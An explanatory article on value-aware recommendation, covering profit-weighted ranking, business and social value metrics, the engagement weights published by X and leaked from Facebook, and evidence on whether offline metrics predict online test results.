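# Value-aware recommendation: re-ranking, training objectives and reinforcement learning for business, user and social value

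## How recommenders rank items, and what value-aware ranking changes

A recommender selects and orders items, such as products, videos or posts, for a particular user. Most recommenders order items by a relevance score, which is the model's estimate of how likely the user is to click, buy or otherwise choose each one. A value-aware recommender also takes into account the value of a recommendation, which may be a shop's profit on a sale, a user's satisfaction a month later, or some public good.

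### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

Recommenders learn from a log of which users viewed, clicked or bought which items. In GroupLens, a news recommender from 1994, readers rated articles and the software predicted each reader's missing ratings from those of like-minded readers, a method called collaborative filtering. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) describes how research has since moved from ratings to implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a system records without asking the user for an opinion. This feedback is usually stored as a table of users and items, with a 1 where a user viewed or bought an item and a blank everywhere else. A blank can mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. The 1s are also an unreliable sign of what users value, because people sometimes buy things they regret.

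A model turns this table into a relevance score for every pair of user and item. In matrix factorisation, a common method, training gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. The score is

$$\hat r_{u,i} = p_u^{\top} q_i,$$

which means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the recorded interactions. For a pair with no record, the score is the prediction.

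A large platform cannot run its best model on every item fast enough to serve users. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, put real catalogues at up to hundreds of millions of items. Platforms therefore work in stages. A lightweight model retrieves some hundreds of candidates, perhaps a thousand, a heavier model scores them, and a last step sets the order the user sees. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 industrial papers and give four stages: recall (another word for retrieval), coarse ranking, fine ranking and re-ranking.

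Engineers usually tune each stage for its own task rather than for the final outcome, a weakness that *UniSGR* (2026) aims to fix. This matters for value because later stages cannot recover a profitable item that the retrieval model drops.

Some companies have replaced the whole cascade with a single generative model, which produces item identifiers token by token, much as a language model produces text. *UniPinRec* (2026), which describes a system at Pinterest, cites deployments at several companies and evidence that this kind of retrieval does not clearly improve on older methods. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 generative recommenders were still usually used as the retrieval stage of an ordinary cascade.

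### How engineers judge a ranking

Two common measures are the click-through rate and the conversion rate. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the platform showed the item. The conversion rate is the share of users who take the action the platform wants, usually a purchase. Firms count conversions per click, per visit or per recommendation, so two published rates may not be comparable. Zou and Sun explain that neither measure is enough for a shop, because an attractive item may draw clicks but fail to sell if it costs too much, while a page of cheap items may sell quickly and still leave total sales revenue low.

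A platform can test whether a new version is better by running an online test, also called an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the current system or the new one, without telling them which they have, and compares the outcomes. According to Castells and Jannach, these tests typically take weeks. Engineers must also bring the new version up to production standard before anyone knows whether it works, and if it is bad, real customers are exposed to it.

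An easier alternative is the offline hold-out test. Researchers train the model on part of a log, often 80 per cent or more, and check whether it ranks highly the items that users chose in the hidden remainder. Splitting the log by date is better than splitting it at random, because a random split can leak future information into training. For example, the model may learn from June data that an item became popular and then "predict" a purchase in May. Users never see the recommendations being tested, and offline scores often correlate poorly with online results.

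The most familiar offline metric is probably normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Let $x_j$ be the grade that the hidden data give to the item in position $j$. In the version that *Greedy SLIM* (2024) uses, a list of $k$ items has

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{2^{x_j}-1}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{the highest DCG@}k\text{ that any order could reach}}.$$

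The numerator gives a high grade much more weight than a middling one, and the logarithm reduces the credit for items further down the page.

Suppose a kitchen shop ranks three items for a customer: a tea towel, then a chopping board, then a cast-iron pan. In the hidden data the customer bought the towel (grade 2), ignored the board (grade 0) and clicked on the pan (grade 1). The gains are 3, 0 and 1, so

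$$\mathrm{DCG@}3 = \frac{3}{\log_2 2} + \frac{0}{\log_2 3} + \frac{1}{\log_2 4} = 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.$$

The best possible order is towel, pan, board, with a DCG of $3 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.631$. The list's NDCG is therefore $3.5/3.631 = 0.964$, close to the maximum of 1. The calculation doesn't include what the shop earns from each item.

### The top-k problem, with and without value

De Biasio, Montagna and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of value-aware recommender systems*, write the traditional task as a choice of $k$ items. Among all lists $L$ of length $k$, find the one with the highest summed score for user $u$:

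$$\max_{L} \sum_{i \in L} \hat r_{u,i}.$$

The solution is easy. Sort the items by score and take the first $k$. In the simplest value-aware version each item also carries a value $v_i$, such as the profit on one sale, and the task becomes

$$\max_{L} \sum_{i \in L} \hat r_{u,i} \cdot v_i.$$

The computer still only has to sort, but now by the product. Give the kitchen shop room for two recommendations, and let the relevance score be the probability of a purchase:

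| Item | Relevance score | Profit per sale (dollars) | Score × profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea towel | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Chopping board | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Cast-iron pan | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 |

Ranking by relevance shows the towel and the board, for an expected 0.50 purchases and 1.60 dollars of profit per customer. Ranking by the product shows the board and the pan, for 0.30 purchases and 1.80 dollars. This raises expected profit by 12.5 per cent but cuts expected purchases by 40 per cent. For the customer in the hidden data, the new order of all three items (board, pan, towel) has an NDCG of only 0.587.

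Whether that trade is good depends on its later effects. According to several studies in the review, customers who keep getting profitable but irrelevant suggestions may leave, and a one-period sum doesn't count the resulting losses.

Multiplying scores by dollar amounts also requires the size of the scores to be meaningful, whereas sorting by relevance needs only their order. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the relevance order unchanged, but the products become 2.6, 6.0 and 8.8, which moves the pan to the top. Castells and Jannach point out that many algorithms rank very well with scores that can't be meaningfully interpreted as ratings. Anyone who wants to weight such scores by profit must first convert them into probabilities.

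### Three places to put value

Re-ranking does not change the relevance model. It reorders the model's output by a rule that includes value. One of the simplest rules multiplies each item's relevance score by its profit, as in the kitchen shop example.

An in-objective method puts value into the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. Errors on valuable items then count more than errors on less valuable ones, so the trained model's scores already reflect value.

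Reinforcement learning treats recommendation as a series of decisions, each followed by a numerical reward. Training searches for the policy that accumulates as much reward as possible, where a policy is a rule that maps what the system knows about a user to a recommendation. The reward is how value is measured. Because training maximizes total reward over time, a recommendation that earns no reward today can still be the better choice if it makes the user more likely to return next week.

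Re-ranking, value-weighted training losses and reinforcement learning are all in current use, sometimes inside one system. At the re-ranking stage, *ReAlign* (2026) computes an item's value as a weighted sum of separate estimates for objectives such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares, with weights set by hand. *GPR* (2025), an advertising recommender, weights its training loss so that a conversion counts more than a click, and a click more than an impression (one showing of an ad). The weight also grows with the ad's eCPM, its expected revenue per thousand impressions. GPR then adds reinforcement learning.

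*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) weights the training loss by value and also trains the model to predict an eCPM token, which can be used to re-rank the model's output. Judging by the examples in *Gryphon-v2* (2026), deployed generative recommenders now commonly use reinforcement learning after ordinary training. One of them, OneRec-V2, takes its rewards directly from user feedback.

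### From profit-weighted filtering to a taxonomy

Before the idea had its name, *HPRS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2007) added product profitability to collaborative filtering. A longer article, *Developing recommender systems with the consideration of product profitability for sellers* (Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 2008), gives the details. The method estimates the probability of a purchase from the baskets of similar customers. It then applies the kitchen-shop rule, multiplying that probability by the item's margin (price minus cost) and recommending the items with the highest results.

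They tested it offline on FoodMart, a sample supermarket database in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, which they cut down to 895 customers and 859 items. Across ten settings, the system with margins earned on average 4.3 times the cross-selling profit of the same system without them. The article reports this as an increase of 432 per cent, but its figures give a ratio of 4.32, which is an increase of 332 per cent. Including margins did not reduce accuracy. The best F1, which combines the share of recommended items that customers bought with the share of bought items that the system had recommended, was 0.0143 with margins and 0.0131 without.

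But these numbers are very low. Even in the most precise setting, only about one in fifty recommended items was in the customer's basket. The "profit" was the margin on goods that people had bought without seeing any recommendation, so the test could not show that the system would cause any extra sales. And applying margins did reduce accuracy when Chen and colleagues tried it on a plain bestseller list, the same for every customer. The best F1 fell from 0.0064 to 0.0046.

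The term "value-aware" came from Amatriain and Basilico (2016), in *Past, Present, and Future of Recommender Systems*, a paper for RecSys, the field's main conference. They objected that existing algorithms implicitly treat all items as equally valuable. They proposed that when two items are about equally likely to engage the user, the algorithm should favour the one with more long-term value, which is close to a tie-breaking rule. Ranking by score times profit changes the order much more. In the kitchen shop, it puts a pan with a 10 per cent chance of selling above a towel with a 30 per cent chance.

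The following August RecSys hosted a workshop, *Value-Aware and Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation* (2017), whose organisers started from the observation that the person who receives a recommendation may not be the only party whose goals count. More specialised papers followed. By 2023 there were enough for the systematic review by De Biasio and colleagues, who screened 28,481 titles and abstracts, followed up references, and ended with 109 studies. They sorted the algorithms into four technical classes, which fit the three families like this:

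| Class in the review | What the method does | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Value ranking | Reorders finished scores by a formula that includes value | Re-ranking |
| Value policy | Applies a multi-step strategy to the model's output | Re-ranking |
| Value objective | Changes the function that the model computes or trains on | In-objective |
| Value reinforcement | Puts value into the reward | Reinforcement learning |

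The review makes only one main distinction, between post-processing methods (value ranking and value policy) and in-processing methods (value objective and value reinforcement). It found no methods that alter the data before training.

Value policies are the hardest class to place in this classification. One example recommends relevant items until the customer trusts the shop, then recommends profitable ones. Like reinforcement learning, this method plans over time, but it follows a plan that people wrote instead of learning one. Other value policies change an item's price as well as its place in the list.

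Value-objective methods were the most common for recommending products and media such as films and music, while value-reinforcement methods were the most common for advertising and news.

De Biasio and colleagues used "value" to mean economic value throughout. A companion review, *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), is narrower still, covering 135 papers on systems that use price and profit information to raise profitability directly. Amatriain and Basilico (2016) took a broader view and also wanted algorithms that respect users' own values and do not reinforce prejudice. The formulas work for either conception, since $v_i$ can stand for anything that can be quantified.

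## Deciding what counts as value and putting numbers on it

The kitchen shop could multiply each relevance score by a profit because every item had a price and a cost. Most platforms have no profit figure for each item. A film service collects the same fee whichever film a subscriber watches, and a social network doesn't sell the posts it ranks. Anyone building a value-aware recommender for such a platform must first decide what a good outcome is, then find a measurable proxy for it.

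### Five ways to measure value to a business

In *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Jugovac (2019) reviewed published field tests and sorted what companies measured into five groups: clicks, adoption, sales, the distribution of sales, and engagement. The systems they covered are old, but the weaknesses they found in each measure don't depend on the technology.

Clicks are the easiest measure to count, and they generate revenue directly where advertisers pay per click. Elsewhere, extra clicks may have no value. A new method at Google News raised the click-through rate on recommendations by about 30 per cent among fairly active readers, but it took those clicks from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not rise. Clickbait headlines also raise the click-through rate, but only until readers stop trusting the recommendations. Clicks can also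 understate a gain in revenue. At eBay, a new ranking method increased clicks by 3 per cent and revenue by 6 per cent.

Adoption measures count what happens after the click. YouTube counted a click only if the user watched a certain fraction of the video, Netflix counted the titles people played, and eBay counted bids and purchases. Each firm has to choose its own definition, and its choice can make the recommender look better than it is. Nearly everything on Netflix's screen is a recommendation, so nearly everything a subscriber starts will count as a success, including films they don't enjoy. In a mobile game shop, neither item views nor downloads reliably predicted sales, and some algorithms favoured popular games that came with a free trial.

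Sales are closer to what a shop wants, but it is hard to tell which sales the recommender caused. Counting purchases of recommended items can overstate its effect, because customers would have bought some of them anyway. It can also understate the effect. An online grocer's recommender added only 0.3 per cent in direct revenue, from items that customers picked out of the recommendation list, yet sales in one category rose by up to 26 per cent because the suggestions inspired purchases elsewhere in the shop. Where studies measured sales directly, Jannach and Jugovac found typical gains of 1 to 5 per cent, much smaller than many of the reported gains in clicks. They also warn against treating revenue as profit. Recommending discounted goods is an easy way to sell more, but a poor strategy for a retailer that depends on premium products.

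The fourth measure is how sales are distributed across items. A retailer may want to move customers towards high-margin products or away from a few bestsellers. A randomised experiment at a North American online retailer found that recommendations led individual customers to explore more of the catalogue but made total sales less diverse, because similar customers discovered the same products. Sales of popular items rose more than sales of niche items.

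Engagement covers measures such as session length, return visits and playlist additions. Companies usually care about it because they expect engaged users to stay. But it can be badly misleading in a short test. During one such test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug made the search results worse, and queries per user rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted.

Which measure should come first depends mainly on how the company makes money:

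| Revenue model | What a good recommendation earns | Measure to start from | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop selling its own stock | The margin on an extra sale | Profit, with the distribution of sales if some lines matter more | Counting sales that would have happened anyway |
| Marketplace taking a commission | A share of a transaction | Completed transactions and their value | Counting clicks or downloads that lead to no payment |
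| Advertising | An ad click, or more time in which to show ads | Paid clicks, otherwise engagement | Clickbait, and attention taken from elsewhere on the site |
| Subscription | Next month's fee | Retention, with engagement as a proxy | Retention changes slowly and by small amounts |

Netflix is the standard example of a subscription service. Its researchers credited recommendation and personalisation with cutting the rate at which customers leave by several percentage points over the years, and valued them at more than a billion dollars a year. But because so few customers were leaving, the researchers had difficulty attributing a change in that rate to any one change in the algorithm.

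### Customer lifetime value

To compare a little more retention with a little more profit today, a company needs both in the same unit. The usual one is customer lifetime value, the total margin a company expects from a customer, with later payments discounted. Let $m$ be the monthly margin, $r$ the probability that a current customer stays for another month, and $d$ the monthly discount rate. The first payment arrives now. The payment $t$ months from now arrives with probability $r^t$, and each dollar of it is worth $1/(1+d)^t$ today. Adding up all the payments gives

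$$\mathrm{CLV} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} m\left(\frac{r}{1+d}\right)^{t} = \frac{m(1+d)}{1+d-r}.$$

At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a customer with a margin of \$10 a month and 95 per cent monthly retention is worth $10 \times 1.01 / 0.06$, or about \$168. With 96 per cent retention, the denominator falls to 0.05 and the value rises to \$202. The extra percentage point of retention adds about \$34 per customer, or 20 per cent.

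Suppose the service could earn more each month by steering subscribers towards films that are cheap to license, but this would lower retention from 96 to 95 per cent. The monthly margin would have to rise from \$10 to \$12 to break even. But the change would pass a test that measured only this month's profit even if it raised the margin only to \$10.50.

Companies are tempted to use something other than retention because small changes in it are valuable but hard to detect. By the same formula, raising retention from 95 to 95.1 per cent adds \$2.85 per customer, or \$28.5 million across ten million subscribers. An online test would need roughly 740,000 customers in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect). A firm with 50,000 subscribers can't run that test, so it has to use engagement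 or some other proxy that changes more.

A constant retention rate $r$ is a simplification. New customers usually leave faster than old ones, so a company that applies one average rate to everybody will misjudge both groups. Lifetime value also measures only the customer's value to the business, so someone who never opens the app but has forgotten to cancel still counts as a retained customer.

### Value to users and to society

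The simplest evidence of value to users is reported satisfaction, which is what people say when asked, for example, whether a video was worth their time. Platforms can also use these answers as training signals. Welfare is broader and covers how well a person's life goes, including effects that the person doesn't notice or doesn't attribute to the app. Someone may truthfully report enjoying three hours of videos and still be worse off the next day for lack of sleep.

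Social value includes effects on people other than the user. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Jonathan Stray and co-authors from universities, civil society groups and companies including Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC catalogued values relevant to these systems. Some mostly concern the individual, such as usefulness, well-being, control over what one sees, privacy and connection with other people. Others concern a community or society, such as fairness, diversity, constructive discourse, civic engagement and environmental sustainability. The catalogue is useful as a checklist because a team that starts from the data it already has will tend to define value as clicks and watch time. It doesn't provide weights for trading off one value against another, such as privacy against well-being.

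Turning a value from the catalogue of values into a number takes several steps, and each can lose part of what was meant. A team that cares about constructive discourse has to define the term, pick an indicator such as the share of replies that readers judge civil, and build a model that predicts the indicator for a post nobody has replied to yet. Then it has to decide how much predicted civility is worth a lost click.

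Some values can't be scored item by item. Diversity is a property of a list, so a sum of separate item values can't express it. Polarisation is a property of a population, so a ranking team can only score each post on something it hopes is related, such as hostility, and then check in field experiments whether polarisation changes.

### Adding up predicted actions

Social networks usually combine their goals in a weighted sum. For user $u$ and post $i$, a model predicts the probability of each action $a$ that the user might take, such as a like, a reply or a complaint. The platform gives each action a weight $w_a$, and the score is

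$$\mathrm{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,i).$$

Multiplying score by profit is the special case with one action, a purchase, weighted by its margin. In a social feed, the platform decides the weights, such as how many likes a reply is worth, rather than taking them from prices. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the order of posts unchanged.

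Twitter, now called X, published its weights in 2023 along with much of its ranking code. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major social media platform had done this before. Engineers change the weights often and store them outside the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

Twitter also revised the weights almost immediately. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the updated file gave a like 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, a figure probably taken from the earlier version. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article that explains the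 code, lists two of the most extreme 2023 weights, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and about −369 for a report to the moderators.

Here are two invented posts, a holiday photo and a political jibe, scored with those weights:

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
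| Retweet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.810 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.004 | 0.300 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.001 | −0.369 |
| Total | | | 0.368 | | 0.786 |

The jibe scores well above the photo, even though it has a quarter of the photo's expected likes and ten times its chance of a report. It scores higher because of its expected replies, and the formula counts an insulting reply the same as a thank-you. The jibe would drop below the photo only if its chance of a report rose above about 0.21 per cent.

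### What X's 2026 code shows and withholds

In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the new ranking code and repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The first release disappointed researchers, and John Thickstun of Cornell called it a "redacted" version (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted that one of the 2026 releases seemed to lack the weights, without which nobody can tell why one post outranks another (*Code of X's Algorithm Published*).

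On August 13 X published them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
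| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and the number of reports a post has already received does not enter the formula. X explained this in a note the next day, after many readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If so, the report term subtracts on average less than half of what the like term adds ($234/1000 = 0.234$, against 0.5). A weight therefore combines a judgment of how much an action matters with a correction for how rare it is, and the table doesn't separate the two. For example, the penalty for a mute is nearly twice that for a block, but it would be odd to think that a mute matters nearly twice as much.

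If only likes, reposts, replies and reports are counted, the August weights give the photo 0.147 and the jibe 0.111. The lower reply weight has reversed their order. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's detailed reading of the code, describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If the viewer and each author follow each other, the photo scores 0.297 and the jibe 1.011, so the jibe ranks first again.

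The same blog post describes adjustments X makes after computing the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers, and of replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, by 0.75. It cuts an author's second post in the feed to 62.5 per cent of its score and the third to about 44 per cent, then spaces out similar posts. Time spent looking at a post now counts too, at 0.004 points a second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out such passive signals, arguing that people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never share.

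X has kept changing the numbers. Peter Mick, who follows each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from 86 to 79, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note in the code that X doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. He couldn't confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

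According to an anonymous inventory, *What's missing* (2026), X's release omits the live model's trained parameters, the advertising auction, the way X builds each user's history of actions and several cut-off values. Without those parameters, nobody outside X can compute the probabilities that the weights multiply in the live system. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders can run the ranker themselves, and Antipov mentions artificial data and small configurations for this purpose.

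Publishing code also doesn't prove that X runs it. Musk said in July 2026 that he would invite third parties to check the running system against the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even a successful check would leave out the feedback loop in which users react to the feed and the feed adapts to them, which Narayanan considers one of the most important things to understand. For example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but the effect on how many people saw their posts could have been smaller or larger, and only Twitter could measure it.

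### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had to choose weights for replies and reactions several years earlier, and leaked documents make this the best-recorded case of a platform doing so. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the teams building the news feed would shift their focus from finding relevant content to helping people have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with others is good for well-being, while passively reading articles and watching videos may not be. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said it would favour posts that started conversations between friends and show less from publishers and businesses.

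Facebook's weights became public in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the points system in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the two people were connected. Before those multipliers, four long comments earned 120 points, more than a hundred likes, even if the commenters were quarrelling.

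Facebook's own researchers soon reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published because of the new ranking. A social media team for one party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. The parties had an interest in the matter, and their accounts are not experimental evidence. But they describe a change in the supply of posts, which an ordinary online test would miss because that supply is much the same for both groups of users.

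Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, on the theory that posts that drew many reactions kept people engaged. One employee warned at the time that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and abuse. By 2019 company data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

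Angry reactions supplied a small share of the total points. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week, so even at five points each, angry reactions contributed about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, so they could still affect ranking, which depends on the differences between posts.

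Staff proposed lowering the weight for anger several times in 2019, but managers were reluctant to treat emotions differently. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had been posting to lift items up the feed. After the change to anger, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before.

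Changing how reshares were ranked was harder. Hagey and Horwitz reported that employees wanted to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did so for civic and health topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it meant a material loss of MSI. MSI, introduced as a proxy for users' well-being, had become a target that the company defended despite evidence of harm. In August 2021 Facebook said it would also give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

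Facebook said it made the 2018 change for users' well-being, and there is some support for this. In the same month, Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. Internal documents point to another motive, since comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017 and staff worried that people who stopped interacting would eventually leave. Facebook could have had both motives, because a company can give up hours of video viewing to get its users talking again. It denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, pointing out that partisan hostility had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The leaked findings don't contradict this, as they concern which posts gained from the weights and don't measure how much angrier anyone became.

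### Setting the weights, and who sets them

Much of this work is hand tuning, in which engineers propose weights, run an online test and debate the results. The method is flexible, and people can reject a change that improves the metrics for a bad reason. But it scales poorly. Ten actions have nine independent ratios between their weights, and trying every combination of just three levels of each would take 19,683 tests.

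A computer can find good weights with fewer tests by fitting a statistical model to the tests already run and using it to pick the next weights to try. Agarwal and colleagues at LinkedIn described such a system in *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems* (2018). Management chose the balance it wanted between the company's metrics, and the system searched for the weights that came closest to it.

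Surveys can be used to estimate the weights from users' answers. In an invented example, a platform asks people whether posts were worth their time. Half say yes about posts they took no action on, 80 per cent about posts they only liked, and 60 per cent about posts they only replied to. A like then adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a yes and a reply adds 10, so a reply should get a third of the weight of a like. Twitter's 2023 file gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Real surveys have weaknesses, though. The people who answer may not be typical, and users report posts so rarely that a survey covering several thousand posts might not include a reported one. Someone also has to choose the question, and "Was this worth your time?" would produce a different feed from "Did this make you better informed?"

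At Facebook and X, the company made the final decisions, and one man at each made the large ones. X has invited the public to propose changes to its code, but X decides which to accept. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* treats it as an open problem how the groups that a recommender affects could help define its values and settle the trade-offs.

Another answer is to let users set the weights themselves. In September 2026, Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta launched MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. Users can inspect and change how the feed works (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). This approach suits values such as usefulness and control, where the person choosing is also the person affected. It helps less when someone is the subject of a false rumour, because that person has no say over the weights in other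 people's feeds.

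## Checking whether offline accuracy predicts online results

After choosing weights or training a new model, a team still has to find out whether the new ranking delivers more value than the old one. An online test can measure this, but each takes weeks of live traffic, so a platform can test only a few of the versions its engineers produce. The engineers usually choose those few by an offline metric such as NDCG, which works only if versions that score better on logged data also tend to do better with real users. Published comparisons of offline and online results range from no correlation to 97 per cent agreement on which of two rankers is better.

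### Where offline and online results disagreed

*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) tested several recommenders on a Swiss news site, first offline and then live. The offline log covered three weeks in which the site had no recommender, with about 228,000 clicks on 28,500 stories. After each click, a recommender proposed three stories and scored a hit if the reader's next click was on one of them. Proposing the most popular stories gave the highest hit rate, and proposing random stories gave the lowest, about 1 per cent. The team's own method, which uses "context trees" to predict the next story from the sequence a reader has followed, fell between the two.

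In the live test, the software assigned each visit at random to one of the three methods. Context trees now came first, random stories second and the most popular stories last. In visits of six to ten articles, readers clicked on 13.1 per cent of the context-tree recommendations and 9.7 per cent of the random ones, a relative difference of 35 per cent. The click rate for the most popular stories stayed below 7 per cent for visits of any length, probably because readers had already seen them on the front page. The offline test had ranked the most popular stories above random ones, so using it to choose between these two simple methods would have meant picking the worse one.

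Booking.com, the travel site, compared many more models. In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) compared each new model's offline gain with its effect on a business measure, such as the conversion rate, in a randomised test. Both were measured against a model that had already proved successful online. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the paper, reports a correlation of −0.1 across 23 comparisons, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between offline and online gains and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

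With only 23 points, that figure is imprecise. The usual formula gives a 90 per cent confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. The models were also an unusual group, since all the old ones were good and most of the new ones had beaten them offline. The data therefore provide little evidence on whether an offline metric can identify a bad model. Booking.com still used offline scores for roughly that purpose, as a "health check".

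At Netflix, too, offline experiments were not "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like", according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). The offline experiments used members' past engagement, while the online tests focused on retention and medium-term engagement. Netflix also never deployed the winning entry of its Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, because it wasn't clear that the extra accuracy would justify the engineering work.

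Jannach and Jugovac looked for studies that had compared the same algorithms offline and with real people. They cite eight in which the most accurate model offline did not perform best with users, and three in which offline results did predict the results with users. Some of these studies asked volunteers for their opinions instead of measuring behaviour on a live site, so the counts include more than online tests.

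### Where they agreed

One of the three is about the eBay ranker that raised revenue twice as much as clicks. It replaced a hand-tuned linear model. The new model estimated the probability of purchase from how users had responded to earlier recommendations, so it learned from the same kind of situation in which eBay later tested it.

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders, from random choice to neural networks, in six simulated environments. In a typical one, 1,000 users rated items from a catalogue of 1,700. The researchers scored each recommender on an initial set of ratings, then let it make recommendations and learn from the responses. In all six environments, recommenders with a higher offline NDCG later earned higher average ratings, but beyond a certain point further gains in NDCG raised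 those ratings very little.

One exception was AutoRec, a neural model that did little better than random at the start but quickly matched the best recommenders once it could learn from responses to its own recommendations. Krauth and colleagues also drew the initial ratings uniformly from all pairs of users and items. This made it easier for offline and online results to agree than it would be on a real platform, where the log contains mostly items the previous system showed.

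The strongest evidence that offline metrics agree with online results comes from Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers by interleaving. This method merges the results of two rankers into one list and records which ranker's products the customer buys. The study also computed 36 offline metrics on about two million replayed queries and counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the ranker whose products had sold more units.

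NDCG over the top ten results, with grades taken from actual purchases, agreed with the online result on 107 of 114 pairs (94 per cent). It agreed on 98 of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant online difference (97 per cent), but on only 9 of the 13 pairs without one.

The choice of grades mattered more than the formula. When Wang and colleagues graded products by their estimated probability of purchase, agreement fell to between 62 and 75 per cent across all pairs. Yet differences in NDCG with these grades were statistically significant for more than 99 per cent of all pairs of rankers. A small offline p-value therefore shows only that two rankers differ on that metric, and the one with the higher score may still perform worse online.

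Online results are probably easier to predict from offline accuracy in search than in recommendation, because the customer has typed in what they want. Interleaving also measures only which of two rankers customers prefer to buy from when the results of both are mixed in one list. It can't show whether either ranker would increase the total they buy.

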